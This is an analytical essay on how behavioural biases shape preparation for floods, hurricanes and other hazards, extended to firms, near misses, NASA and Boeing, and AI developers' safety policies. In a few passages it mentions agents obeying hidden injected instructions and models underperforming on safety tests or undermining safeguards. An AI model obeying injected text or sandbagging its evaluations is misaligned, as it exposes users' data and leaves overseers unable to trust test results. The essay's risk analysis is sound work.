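*Inertia* is a tendency to keep to the status quo or the default when the benefit of acting is uncertain. Meyer's second experiment comes closest to showing it. In a game, 130 players could buy permanent improvements to a house and seasonal ones that expired each year, and did best by buying everything at once. They eventually reached more than 80% of full protection, but when the seasonal measures expired, many players did not replace them until storms arrived. This fits inertia, because protection ended unless the player acted, but it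 also fits the learning rule, because players were again waiting for a loss.

Flood insurance has the same ambiguity. An NFIP policy ends if the owner does not pay the next premium, so inertia would lead people both to put off buying a policy and to let it lapse. If policies renewed automatically, inertia would lead people to keep them. Researchers can separate inertia from a considered decision to drop coverage only by comparing the two arrangements.

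### Optimism and simplification

Meyer and Kunreuther use *optimism* to mean a tendency to underestimate the likelihood of future losses. *Dynamics of hurricane risk perception* reports that after two mild seasons, people saw less risk from hurricanes and became more likely to think that others would suffer a major hurricane before they did.

Surveys by Milch and colleagues, however, found that as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached, residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds at their homes, on average by a factor of five. Yet only 13% of those threatened by Isaac and 17% of those threatened by Sandy expected any personal harm. They may have been too optimistic about what the storms would do to them, but we would need to know how many were harmed to tell.

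Experience of a hazard can also make people less worried about it. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which 356 Florida residents followed an imaginary hurricane through television reports, websites and video clips of neighbours. Those who had lived through a real hurricane were less worried and planned fewer preparations than the others, even if the real one had damaged their property. The researchers suggest that many had experienced only the edges of the 2004 and 2005 storms and thought they had seen the worst. But hurricane experience was not randomly assigned, and some of these people may have been calmer because they knew how to cope. Some also planned to prepare later, and by the end over 90% of all participants intended to stock up on food and water.

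*Simplification* is the tendency to consider only a few of the relevant facts. Flooding was the main danger in all four of the hurricanes that Milch and colleagues studied, but before Hurricane Earl, 79% of respondents said wind worried them most and 6% said flooding did. Before Isaac, 40% of those living within 500 feet of water thought wind was the main risk. The mistake is expensive for owners whose insurance covers wind but not floods, and 12% of respondents during Irene did not know whether their policy covered floods. The residents aren't entirely to blame, since official warnings rank hurricanes by wind speed. Clearer warnings might correct the error without changing how people think.

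### Herding

*Herding* is the tendency to base one's choices on what others do. Copying neighbours can be sensible if they know more, so the best tests involve neighbours who are wrong. Meyer and Kunreuther (2005), in *An Experimental Analysis of Learning from Experience about Natural-Hazards*, placed people in simulated communities where they could invest in protection against earthquakes and watch what others did. Players tended to match the local level of investment, which was too low. They kept paying for measures that did nothing and underinvested in those that worked.

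In the Florida simulation, the researchers chose at random whether three of the four neighbours in the video clips were worried or calm. Participants who watched clips of mostly calm neighbours planned fewer preparations than those who watched mostly worried ones. But only about 16% of participants watched any clips, and they may have been unusually interested in what neighbours thought. The surveys during real hurricanes also give little support for herding. Between 3% and 13% of respondents named friends or neighbours as a recent source of information, while almost 90% named television. Hardly anyone who planned to stay gave friends or relatives as the main reason.

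Milch and colleagues note that earlier research found a strong effect of seeing others prepare, and that people may not notice this influence or like to admit to it. Television may also have some of the same influence as neighbours. Gallagher found that when a flood struck part of a television market, flood insurance take-up also rose in the communities that stayed dry, by about a third as much as in the flooded ones. The rise was just as large when the dry and flooded communities had different flood histories, so people were not responding more to news that was more relevant to their own risk.

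### Budgets, prices and government aid

Many people go without insurance for reasons that involve no bias. As Michel-Kerjan and colleagues point out, some families live paycheck to paycheck and must choose between flood insurance, health insurance and replacing bald tyres. Meyer's games show that people protect themselves too little even without a budget limit, but cannot show how many real households would buy insurance if they had more money.

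Insurance may also be a poor buy. Gallagher reports that the NFIP charged most homeowners 30–40% more than their expected losses, to cover its running costs. Someone who could absorb a flood loss might reasonably decline at that price. Other customers were heavily subsidised, and *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied some whose premiums went up. About a quarter cancelled, although their insurance was still cheaper than a fair rate. Cancellations closely followed periods of bad press about the reform, which suggests that people were reacting to more than the price. Some may also have been unable to afford the insurance even with the subsidy.

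Other owners would bear only part of the damage from a flood. Suppose a family has a $300,000 house with a $290,000 mortgage, and a flood does $100,000 of damage. If the lender cannot pursue its other assets, the family can stop paying and walk away, losing its $10,000 stake and its credit rating. The lender bears most of the damage. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* presents evidence that this affects demand for insurance, which rises and falls with the share of the house that owners hold free of debt. These families resemble the start-up that cannot lose more than the $500,000 it has. They neglect the hazard partly because someone else will pay, so even the evidence from households does not fully separate errors of judgement from incentives.

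Government aid could either reduce or increase insurance coverage. Before a flood, the hope of aid makes insurance less attractive. Afterwards, aid can increase the number of policies because recipients must keep their homes insured. That rule may explain some of the jump that Gallagher found in flooded communities, but it cannot explain the increase in unflooded communities that had only seen the flood on television.

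Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people kept flood insurance policies inside and outside official high-risk zones, and took this as a sign that homeowners ignore probabilities. But "Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance," in *Resources*, reports that policies last longer in high-risk areas, where many owners are also legally required to insure. If that is right, people respond to risk or to the law more than the earlier study implied.

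### Whether the list could ever be wrong

Six biases can explain almost any result after the fact. If people prepare more after a disaster and then relax, amnesia can explain it. If hurricane survivors prepare less than newcomers, optimism can explain it, and if experience makes no difference, inertia can. Myopia, optimism and herding could likewise each explain why a manager ships an AI agent with a known flaw.

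The categories also overlap. Meyer and Kunreuther offer multi-year insurance contracts as a remedy for both amnesia and simplification. Kunreuther and Meyer describe the threshold rule as a form of optimism, although ignoring the size of a loss looks more like simplification. Milch and colleagues sorted similar behaviour into five obstacles instead of six, including poor understanding of storms and misleading experience.

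This objection is serious if the list is used as a theory, but less so if it is used as a catalogue. Claims about a particular bias can be proved wrong, and some have been. The Florida researchers tested a popular idea that busy hurricane seasons wear people out. Some participants read about a season of destructive storms and others about a quiet one, but this made no difference to how much they worried or prepared. Meyer's finding about avoided losses could also have gone the other way, since players saw those losses on the screen after every storm. A bias explains neglect only if someone states in advance what people would do with it and without it.

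### The behavioural risk audit

Meyer and Kunreuther doubt that people can be trained out of these biases, and propose designing protective measures that work despite them. Their method, the *behavioural risk audit*, has five steps. A planner first picks a hazard and the people it threatens, then works out how each bias might affect their beliefs. The third step is to identify the resulting gap in preparation, and the fourth is to find a remedy for each. Finally, the planner decides which remedies to introduce first, given the money available and how well they combine. For floods, the result might look like this:

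| Bias | Likely error | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Rejecting a worthwhile measure because of its upfront cost | A long-term loan, with repayments smaller than the saving on insurance |
| Amnesia | Letting a policy lapse as memories fade | A policy lasting several years that renews automatically |
| Optimism | Underestimating the chance of a flood | Quoting the chance over 25 years |
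| Inertia | Putting off the purchase of insurance | Including flood cover in home insurance unless the owner opts out |
| Simplification | Looking only at the low probability | Describing a worst-case storm |
| Herding | Copying neighbours who are unprotected | A seal, awarded after inspection, for houses that meet a safety standard |

Kunreuther (2018), in *Improving the National Flood Insurance Program*, recommends using the audit to design reforms to American flood insurance. Neither Meyer and Kunreuther nor Kunreuther and Meyer report a trial comparing planners who used the whole audit with planners who did not. Researchers have tested some of the individual remedies, but one remedy's success would not show that the audit leads planners to better remedies than ordinary planning does.

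The audit also has no step for checking whether a suspected bias actually affects a family's decision. A planner could fill in all six rows for families who cannot afford insurance, or whose lender would bear most of the loss. Opt-out insurance would then give the first group a bill they cannot pay, and the second would have good reason to opt out.

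## Which biases carry over to managers and firms

Kunreuther and Meyer recommend the behavioural risk audit to firms as well as families, because they think the six biases affect organisations too. But most of the evidence comes from homeowners and people playing games, and a company differs from a household in ways that could make its judgement better or worse.

### Why companies might judge risks differently

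An airline has more incidents to learn from than a family on a flood plain, which may remember only one flood. Most flight safety investigators work inside airlines, where they review brief reports of near misses and minor failures, according to *The invisible work of risk management* in the magazine *Risk and Regulation*. Large companies can also get advice from insurers, and they usually make their biggest decisions in boards and committees. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) adds that managers are better informed than most people and that market forces should push them to act rationally.

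Short-term incentives also work against good judgement in companies. After an explosion at a BP refinery killed fifteen people, an independent panel blamed such incentives for much of the company's underinvestment in safety. The panel pointed out that cutting inspections or maintenance may do no visible harm for years (quoted in Ballesteros and Kunreuther, 2018, *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks*). By the time harm appears, the manager who made the cut may have moved on.

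A manager in that position can neglect a hazard without misjudging anything. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $100,000 and saves $15,000 a year. At a 5% discount rate, five years of savings are worth about $65,000, so a chief executive who expects to leave in five years and cares only about results during their own tenure will turn it down. The company looks myopic because of the executive's employment contract. Reminding the executive of the long-run probability wouldn't change the decision, but paying part of their salary in shares that can't be sold for ten years might.

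Companies also divide knowledge among many people. Ballesteros and Kunreuther report that in the months before September 2008, many front-line employees at AIG and Lehman Brothers feared that the companies' subprime mortgages could be catastrophic, but senior managers did not act on the warnings. They also found that risk managers were often more aware of new hazards than top executives, who were reluctant to prioritize prevention. Such accounts are selective, since nobody writes about the employees whose fears came to nothing. But they show why it can be misleading to ask what "the company" believed, because someone may have an accurate estimate that never reaches the person who decides.

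### Cash reserves after a nearby hurricane

The best evidence from real companies is about how much cash they hold. A hurricane can leave a company needing money for repairs just as its sales stop, so managers hold some cash as a buffer. Dessaint and Matray compared American companies just outside a hurricane's disaster area with companies farther away. Hurricanes suit this purpose because their frequency on the US mainland has been stable since 1850, and one strike does not make another more likely soon afterwards. A manager who had judged the risk correctly before the storm therefore had no reason to change the buffer after it.

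Managers near the disaster area still increased their companies' cash by 1.1% of total assets relative to the distant companies, or about $15 million on average. The cash built up over four quarters and returned to its old level during the following year. At the peak, the companies near the disaster area were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings, and those that mentioned it had increased their cash three times as much as the others.

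Dessaint and Matray consider whether the storm had alerted managers to a danger they had ignored. If so, the managers should have kept the extra cash, because a year or two without a hurricane is normal even where the risk is high and should hardly have lowered their estimate of it. Disruption to the regional economy also seems an unlikely explanation, because sales and profits at the nearby companies did not change noticeably, and cash also rose at companies too far away for any disruption to reach them. American companies in earthquake zones even increased their cash after violent earthquakes abroad.

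The size of the managers' mistake is less clear. The amount of cash they set aside is weak evidence of it. A company hit by a hurricane loses about $14 million in market value, and neighbouring companies saved nearly that much, although their own chance of a major strike was only 6%. But a company that will need $14 million after a strike needs all of it whether the chance is 6% or 60%, and it keeps the cash if no storm comes. The stock market provides better evidence, because investors put a lower value on the extra cash, as if they thought it wasteful. If they were right, the managers protected their companies too much for a while, which is the opposite of neglect, and then corrected themselves. Like Gallagher's homeowners, though, they increased protection after a vivid event and reduced it as the memory faded.

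Managers also seem to get over the shock faster. Their cash was back to normal in about 21 months, while the rise in flood insurance took around nine years to disappear, though the two measures are hard to compare. Companies reacted the first and second time a hurricane struck nearby, but not after that. Experience may have taught them that a near strike provides no new information, or it may have made them indifferent to hurricanes. We can't tell which from the cash data.

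Professional investors react similarly. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers within a disaster region avoided the shares of companies there much more than distant managers did. The difference shrank with time since the disaster and distance from it, and better local information did not explain it. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes by funds on environmental proposals. A fund became more likely to support a proposal at an unaffected company just after a hurricane hit the area where the fund was headquartered.

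### Near misses in the laboratory

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It reveals a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. Participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

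In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures but left out a paragraph about past near misses for one group. Those who read the paragraph felt safer and were more willing to take the risky option.

Surviving a hazard is some evidence of safety, so feeling a little safer afterward can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company knows that attackers sometimes get an agent to obey a hidden instruction. The reviewer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 1% of these successful attacks cause a serious data leak, for an average of 5.5%. If three attacks then succeed without causing a leak, the estimate should fall only to about 4.9%. The attacks also got past the safeguards, so if the reviewer had expected the safeguards to stop them, the overall risk is now higher than it seemed. The reviewer would be wrong to take the absence of leaks as proof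 that the safeguards work.

The description of a near miss can reverse its effect on risk-taking. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Writing "no customer data was lost" in an incident report encourages the first view, even when "the attacker had access to 40,000 records and took none" would be just as true.

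Safety specialists may be less vulnerable. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety professionals, says that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before an accident has happened. The NASA results suggest that technical knowledge of a hazardous field isn't enough protection. If so, it matters a good deal whether a safety specialist or a product manager reads the incident reports.

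### What airlines learn

Airlines should be better than almost anyone at learning from accidents and near misses, since they have reporting systems, investigators and strong reasons to avoid a crash. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines American data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

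Obvious dangers include fire on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before. *BYU study*, in the business newspaper The Enterprise, reports that airlines learned nothing from near misses involving faulty cockpit displays, false alarms and poor handling of an aircraft as it slowed down after landing. Some of this may be sensible, since an airline loses little by ignoring false alarms if they seldom contribute to crashes. The lack of improvement also doesn't show whether investigators overlooked the reports or studied them and found nothing useful. Madsen and colleagues reply that accidents usually come from several faults at once, so a fault that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

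The result suggests that firms can overcome amnesia, since airlines learned from other airlines' crashes. Optimism seems harder to overcome, because even with a good reporting system, airlines did not learn from events that looked harmless. Many AI failures also look harmless until someone uses them in an attack.

Leadership seems to affect whether an organisation recognises near misses. Peter Madsen also took part in a study of NASA's unmanned missions that, according to Design World, used records of in-flight anomalies from 1989 to 2010. When NASA's leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project, the organisation more often recognised near misses instead of treating them as successes. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, adds that employees are good at sensing what managers really value, so managers have to back up their talk about safety with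 action. The NASA finding is a correlation from one agency, and more important projects may also have had more people looking for anomalies.

### Whether a committee is wiser than its members

Release decisions at large companies usually involve a group, and groups don't reliably correct their members' biases. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed the research and found no general pattern in whether groups are more or less biased than their members. Using a mathematical model, they concluded that either can happen, depending above all on how the group turns individual opinions into a decision.

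Whether majority voting reduces an error depends on how likely each member is to make it. If five committee members each have a 30% chance of underestimating a risk, independently of the others, a majority will underestimate it only 16% of the time. If each member's chance is 70%, a majority will underestimate it 84% of the time. But if any member who judges the risk correctly can convince the others, the committee fails only when all five are wrong, which happens 17% of the time even in the 70% case. In a real company, the members have often read the same news and have the same launch bonus, so their errors won't be independent and a larger committee will help less.

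Experimental results are fairly consistent with this. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, report that discussion reduced overconfidence by 24% in one study, and that groups made fewer errors in several kinds of risky choice. Groups do best when a member who knows the right answer can demonstrate it. A security researcher can show a release committee that an attack works but not how many criminals will use it next year, so the committee is more likely to be right about whether the attack works than about how widely it will be used.

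Groups do worse than individuals in other respects. They were more willing to put further money into a failing project, so a committee may be less likely than a single manager to cancel a launch after two years of work. Kugler and colleagues also describe how groups keep discussing what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one or two members have. *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* reports that when individuals ignored general frequencies in favour of details of the case, groups ignored them even more. The popular idea of "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit group suppress doubts to avoid conflict, has much weaker experimental support.

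*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on foreign policy biases that make conflict more likely. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push decisions in a hawkish direction.

Kugler and colleagues conclude that groups are more rational than individuals but also more selfish, partly because members support one another in being greedy and no single member can be held responsible. In a game where each side gains by betraying the other, groups betrayed more often. At a company whose failures harm other people, a committee may therefore correct an engineer's underestimate of a risk but care less than the engineer would about the losses those people bear.

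### What executives told interviewers

Over five years, Howard Kunreuther and the management professor Michael Useem led interviews with executives and risk managers at more than 100 S&P 500 companies. Information technology firms made up 18% of an early version of the sample (Kunreuther, 2012, *A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events*). Kunreuther and Useem conclude from these interviews in *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018) that managers are short-sighted, stick to the status quo and ignore risks that fall below their "threshold of concern".

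More than three quarters of the companies already had routines for identifying threats, yet many had adopted major protective measures only after a severe disaster. One technology firm spent $400 million on its Japanese factories after the 2011 earthquake had stopped all seven production lines in a plant, a possibility it had not planned for. Boards took up computer security in a similar way. Useem told Knowledge at Wharton that directors who had rarely discussed it fifteen years earlier "watched with horror" as hackers struck the retailer Target and others. Their reaction isn't necessarily a bias, because a break-in at a competitor may show that attackers have found a method that works on everyone, whereas a hurricane in the next county provides no new information about the risk at home.

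Kunreuther told BRINK, in *Which Biases Are Impacting Your Decision Making*, that the threshold error was the most common mistake, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Ballesteros and Kunreuther illustrate thresholds by quoting an oil company's risk manager, who explained that staff report a possible $100 million loss to regional leaders and any plausible fatality to top leaders. This procedure considers how bad the event would be, which the threshold rule ignores, so it looks more like a remedy for the error than an example of it.

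Insurers are a better example, because judging risk is their business. Before 11 September 2001 they covered terrorism in ordinary property policies at no charge, although bombers had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. After the 2001 attacks, most refused to cover it even for customers willing to pay extremely high premiums. It is hard to see what justified charging nothing before the attacks, though fear of another attack large enough to bankrupt them could justify the later refusal.

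Executives also described preparing for a repeat of the last disaster. After bird flu, one large retailer made a plan for H5 viruses, which was no use when the next outbreak was H1. Other companies learned well. An energy company sent all its repair crews to one area after Hurricane Rita in 2005, and its risk manager told Kunreuther that the mistake helped it prepare for Hurricane Ike three years later. Morgan Stanley began regular evacuation drills after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and kept them up for eight years in which nothing happened. On 11 September 2001, all but six of its roughly 3,700 employees in the South Tower got out. Unlike a household, which has to remember a disaster to stay prepared for it, a company can schedule precautions and keep following them after the people who remember have left.

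These interviews help show how managers think, but they are a poor way to measure bias. Most executives were recalling their worst event after it had happened, when the missing precaution was obvious, and the interviewers had no comparison group of companies that had prepared for disasters that never came. Ballesteros and Kunreuther also weaken part of their own case by arguing that nobody can put reliable probabilities on such shocks. They note that scientists had given a near-zero chance to the kind of tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant. If the experts were that far off, a manager who relied on them was badly informed but not necessarily biased.

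### The verdict, bias by bias

| Bias | Evidence in organisations | Effect compared with households | What it might look like in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Good: cash reserves and fund holdings after disasters | Present, but weakened by repeated experience and fixed routines | Restricting an agent after a publicised attack, then restoring its permissions although test results have not changed |
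| Optimism | Good for near misses, mixed otherwise | Weakened by discussion, but not reliably by incident reporting | Counting an injection that did no damage as a success for the safeguards |
| Myopia | Moderate: the BP inquiry and interviews | Probably strengthened by bonuses and short tenures | Rewarding a team for its launch date and nobody for incidents a year later |
| Simplification | Moderate: group experiments and interviews | Often strengthened when knowledge is scattered | Discussing an attack's success rate but not which files a successful attack could reach |
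| Inertia | Weak: experiments on failing projects and interviews | Unclear | Keeping a risky default because changing it needs approval from several teams |
| Herding | Weak: interviews | Unclear, because firms also learn from rivals and compete with them | Leaving out a safeguard because no rival has it |

Amnesia has the strongest support, though Kunreuther doubts that companies forget quite as households do. Companies don't usually cancel an insurance policy because three years have passed without a claim. Forgetting is a greater danger for precautions that depend on somebody's continued attention, such as having a person check each of an agent's actions, than for those built into the software.

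The rating for myopia depends on how it is defined. If it means an error in how a person weighs the future, the evidence from companies is thin, and Kugler and colleagues report that groups are less prone than individuals to one related error, an excessive fear of short-term losses. If it also includes sensible responses to short-term incentives, such as a one-year bonus, companies are probably worse than households. A family that neglects its roof usually still lives there when it leaks, whereas a manager may have left before the results of neglect appear.

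Herding is the hardest to establish. Ballesteros and Kunreuther found that decisions to strengthen factories often followed those of nearby competitors. They also report that California banks do not require earthquake insurance for mortgages because they fear the extra cost would drive borrowers to other lenders. Competition is enough to explain why the banks all do the same thing, even if none is copying another. An AI company that leaves out a safeguard its rivals lack could likewise be responding to competition. One way to tell would be to check whether it also leaves the safeguard out of products that have no competitor.

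None of these studies measured how staff at an AI developer judge risk. Barkett and colleagues argue from an analogy with past accidents, and the AI race experiment recruited people to play a game. The near-miss experiment would be easy to repeat inside a company. Half the people who approve releases would read a summary of an agent's test results, and the other half would read the same summary plus an account of two attacks that succeeded but did no harm. If the second group were more willing to approve the release, they would be making the mistake Dillon and Tinsley described.

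Repeating the hurricane study would be harder. A researcher could check whether companies tighten their agents' permissions after an attack on a rival and loosen them within two years. But the rival may use a similar model, and attackers copy methods that work, so tightening could be a sound response to new information. The loosening would be better evidence of bias, if the researcher had the company's own test results from both dates. If the success rate of attacks had fallen, the company had a reason to loosen permissions. If the rate had stayed the same, the loosening would suggest that the company had forgotten the risk, unless it had another reason, such as better containment.

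## Accident investigations and the drift of safety standards

An organisation can also become less careful about a hazard it still remembers. For years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers recorded damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, but NASA kept launching. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case.

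### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

According to Vaughan's account, as summarised by Barkett and colleagues, engineers openly reported that the space shuttle's O-rings were eroding. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and with each return the people responsible became more confident that the seals could tolerate some damage. They had first treated erosion as a warning, but came to see it as an expected result of flying.

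Meanwhile, several slips in the launch schedule had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. On the night of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast for the morning, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol told NASA in an emergency teleconference that the O-rings might fail. No shuttle had launched in such cold, so they had little data. That would once have been a reason to wait, but now it left them unable to prove their case, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

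The earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger*'s last mission was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been 38%.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe. This differs from the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly trade safety for gain. If Vaughan is right, bigger fines would do little, because they would change a calculator's decision but not that of a manager who expects no accident. Extra rules may not help much either, because those who approved the launch had followed the rules. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving the power to stop a launch to people who do not answer to the managers responsible for the schedule.

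In practice the two explanations are hard to separate. Schedule pressure is an incentive, and it can lead people to ask for less proof without anyone deciding to take a known risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and self-certification

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 show the same difficulty. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software that could push the nose down. During development it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. This resembles *Challenger*, but Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode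 them under commercial pressure, which fits the amoral calculator explanation about as well.

Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. After decades of mostly successful collaboration, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. A long record of success can therefore cause a regulator's standards to drift, just as it can a company's.

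### Applying the idea to AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger applies a standard from ordinary software security to language models. Because a model's output is unreliable, other software should check it before it triggers any action. Rehberger argues that vendors are abandoning this standard through a series of "temporary" shortcuts, until teams forget why the guardrails existed. Chatbots used to come with a reminder to double-check their answers. Three years after ChatGPT's release, vendors were selling agents that act on such answers while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

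A warning of this kind shows that the vendor knows about the hazard, but not whether it misjudges the risk or knowingly takes it. NASA's engineers also knew about the erosion and wrote it down. Rehberger leaves the question open too, saying that designers are either unaware of the problem or "simply accepting the deviance".

Barkett and colleagues go further and argue that AI laboratories show all four of the mechanisms that they find in past disasters:

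| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI laboratories, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Safe returns despite damaged seals | A model that passes its tests and causes no incident makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable one |
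| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps safety information from those who decide | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally and did not report them systematically | Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives |
| Eroded oversight | Boeing staff did the FAA's safety analysis | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

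The evidence for these four claims varies. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted in AI companies just as it did at NASA, but they cite mainly general works on AI races, three of them published before 2019, rather than records of release decisions. For structural secrecy, they rely on public statements by researchers who resigned. They saw the companies from inside, but researchers satisfied with their employer's handling of safety had less reason to resign or speak out. The claim about false assurance is more plausible because the near-miss experiments found the same error in individuals. The fourth claim is accurate about who runs the tests, but "eroded" is an odd word for it, since the FAA had real authority over Boeing to lose, while Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic.

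*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three colleagues, lists six lessons that AI companies have not learned from earlier disasters. Four of them (poor risk perception, bad incentives, constant rush and a dislike of bad news) largely overlap with the mechanisms in the table. Another lesson is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. At Chernobyl, investigators found no specific component that had failed. An AI company ignores this lesson if it tests a model thoroughly and then treats the result as proof that any agent built on the model is safe, whatever tools the agent has.

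Some companies push responsibility onto operators and users. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person its software had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Yet people who supervise automation tend to stop paying close attention, so the driver was a poor safeguard from the start. Anthropic's rule that users are responsible for whatever Claude does in their browser raises a similar problem if users cannot realistically watch every step.

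Silicon Valley Bank may be Kroll and colleagues' most useful example for AI. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates could do serious damage. It responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. AI companies likewise write the standards they use to judge their own models, and can revise those standards when a result is inconvenient.

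### What disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three disasters show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

Studying only disasters cannot show how often drifting standards lead to one, because it leaves out the organisations that drifted without a disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisations running dangerous technology have a disaster, and all 10 had let their standards drift beforehand. If only 20 of the others had drifted, a third of drifting organisations had a disaster, and drift is an alarming sign. If 700 of the others had drifted, the figure is 1 in 71. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, including healthcare and rail. The process is evidently not unique to NASA, but if it is that common, most cases probably end without a catastrophe.

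After an accident, investigators know which of many recorded anomalies mattered, and in hindsight a decision to tolerate it looks like drift. The memo justifying that decision may be much the same as one written by engineers who correctly judged another anomaly to be harmless.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence from AI companies fits organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose studying how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen the thresholds for action. If standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench clauses that let a company match its rivals.

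This is a good test of whether competition drives the revisions, but a weaker test of normalization. An amoral calculator would also relax a policy when a rival got ahead, and so would a well-meaning company that thought holding back alone would achieve nothing. To show normalization, a researcher would also need evidence that people at the company had come to see the risk as smaller than the test results justified. Barkett and colleagues have not run the test, but a few revisions suggest what it might find.

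### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it then requires. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it revised the framework in April 2025 because stronger models would soon need dependable safeguards, because it had learned more about the risks, and because it wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. The first two reasons suggest learning and the third suggests production pressure, although faster tests aren't necessarily worse.

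The changes were mixed too. OpenAI began studying whether models might underperform on safety tests or undermine their safeguards. But it moved persuasion out of the framework and gave safety drills a lower priority. It also said it might relax safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Barkett and colleagues would count this kind of clause as a sign of drift.

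Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and found no demands. They also found that the framework gives no priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 kinds of risk in a standard catalogue. The finding of no demands is weaker than it seems, because it rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file, and no voluntary policy could meet that standard. The paper also claims that OpenAI encouraged the release of models with "medium" dangerous abilities by dropping that rating, but the company had already released its o1 model with a medium rating under the old version.

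The point about authority is stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without consulting it. The board can reverse the decision, but the advisers cannot block it, much as the Thiokol engineers could object to a launch but not stop it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, found that the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it said the document was not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

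### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clause about competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has grown with each major version. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development or release whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also turned many of the stronger safeguards planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

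In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model when it needs time to make the model safe, but only if the company has a clear lead or all its leading competitors have strong safety measures of their own.

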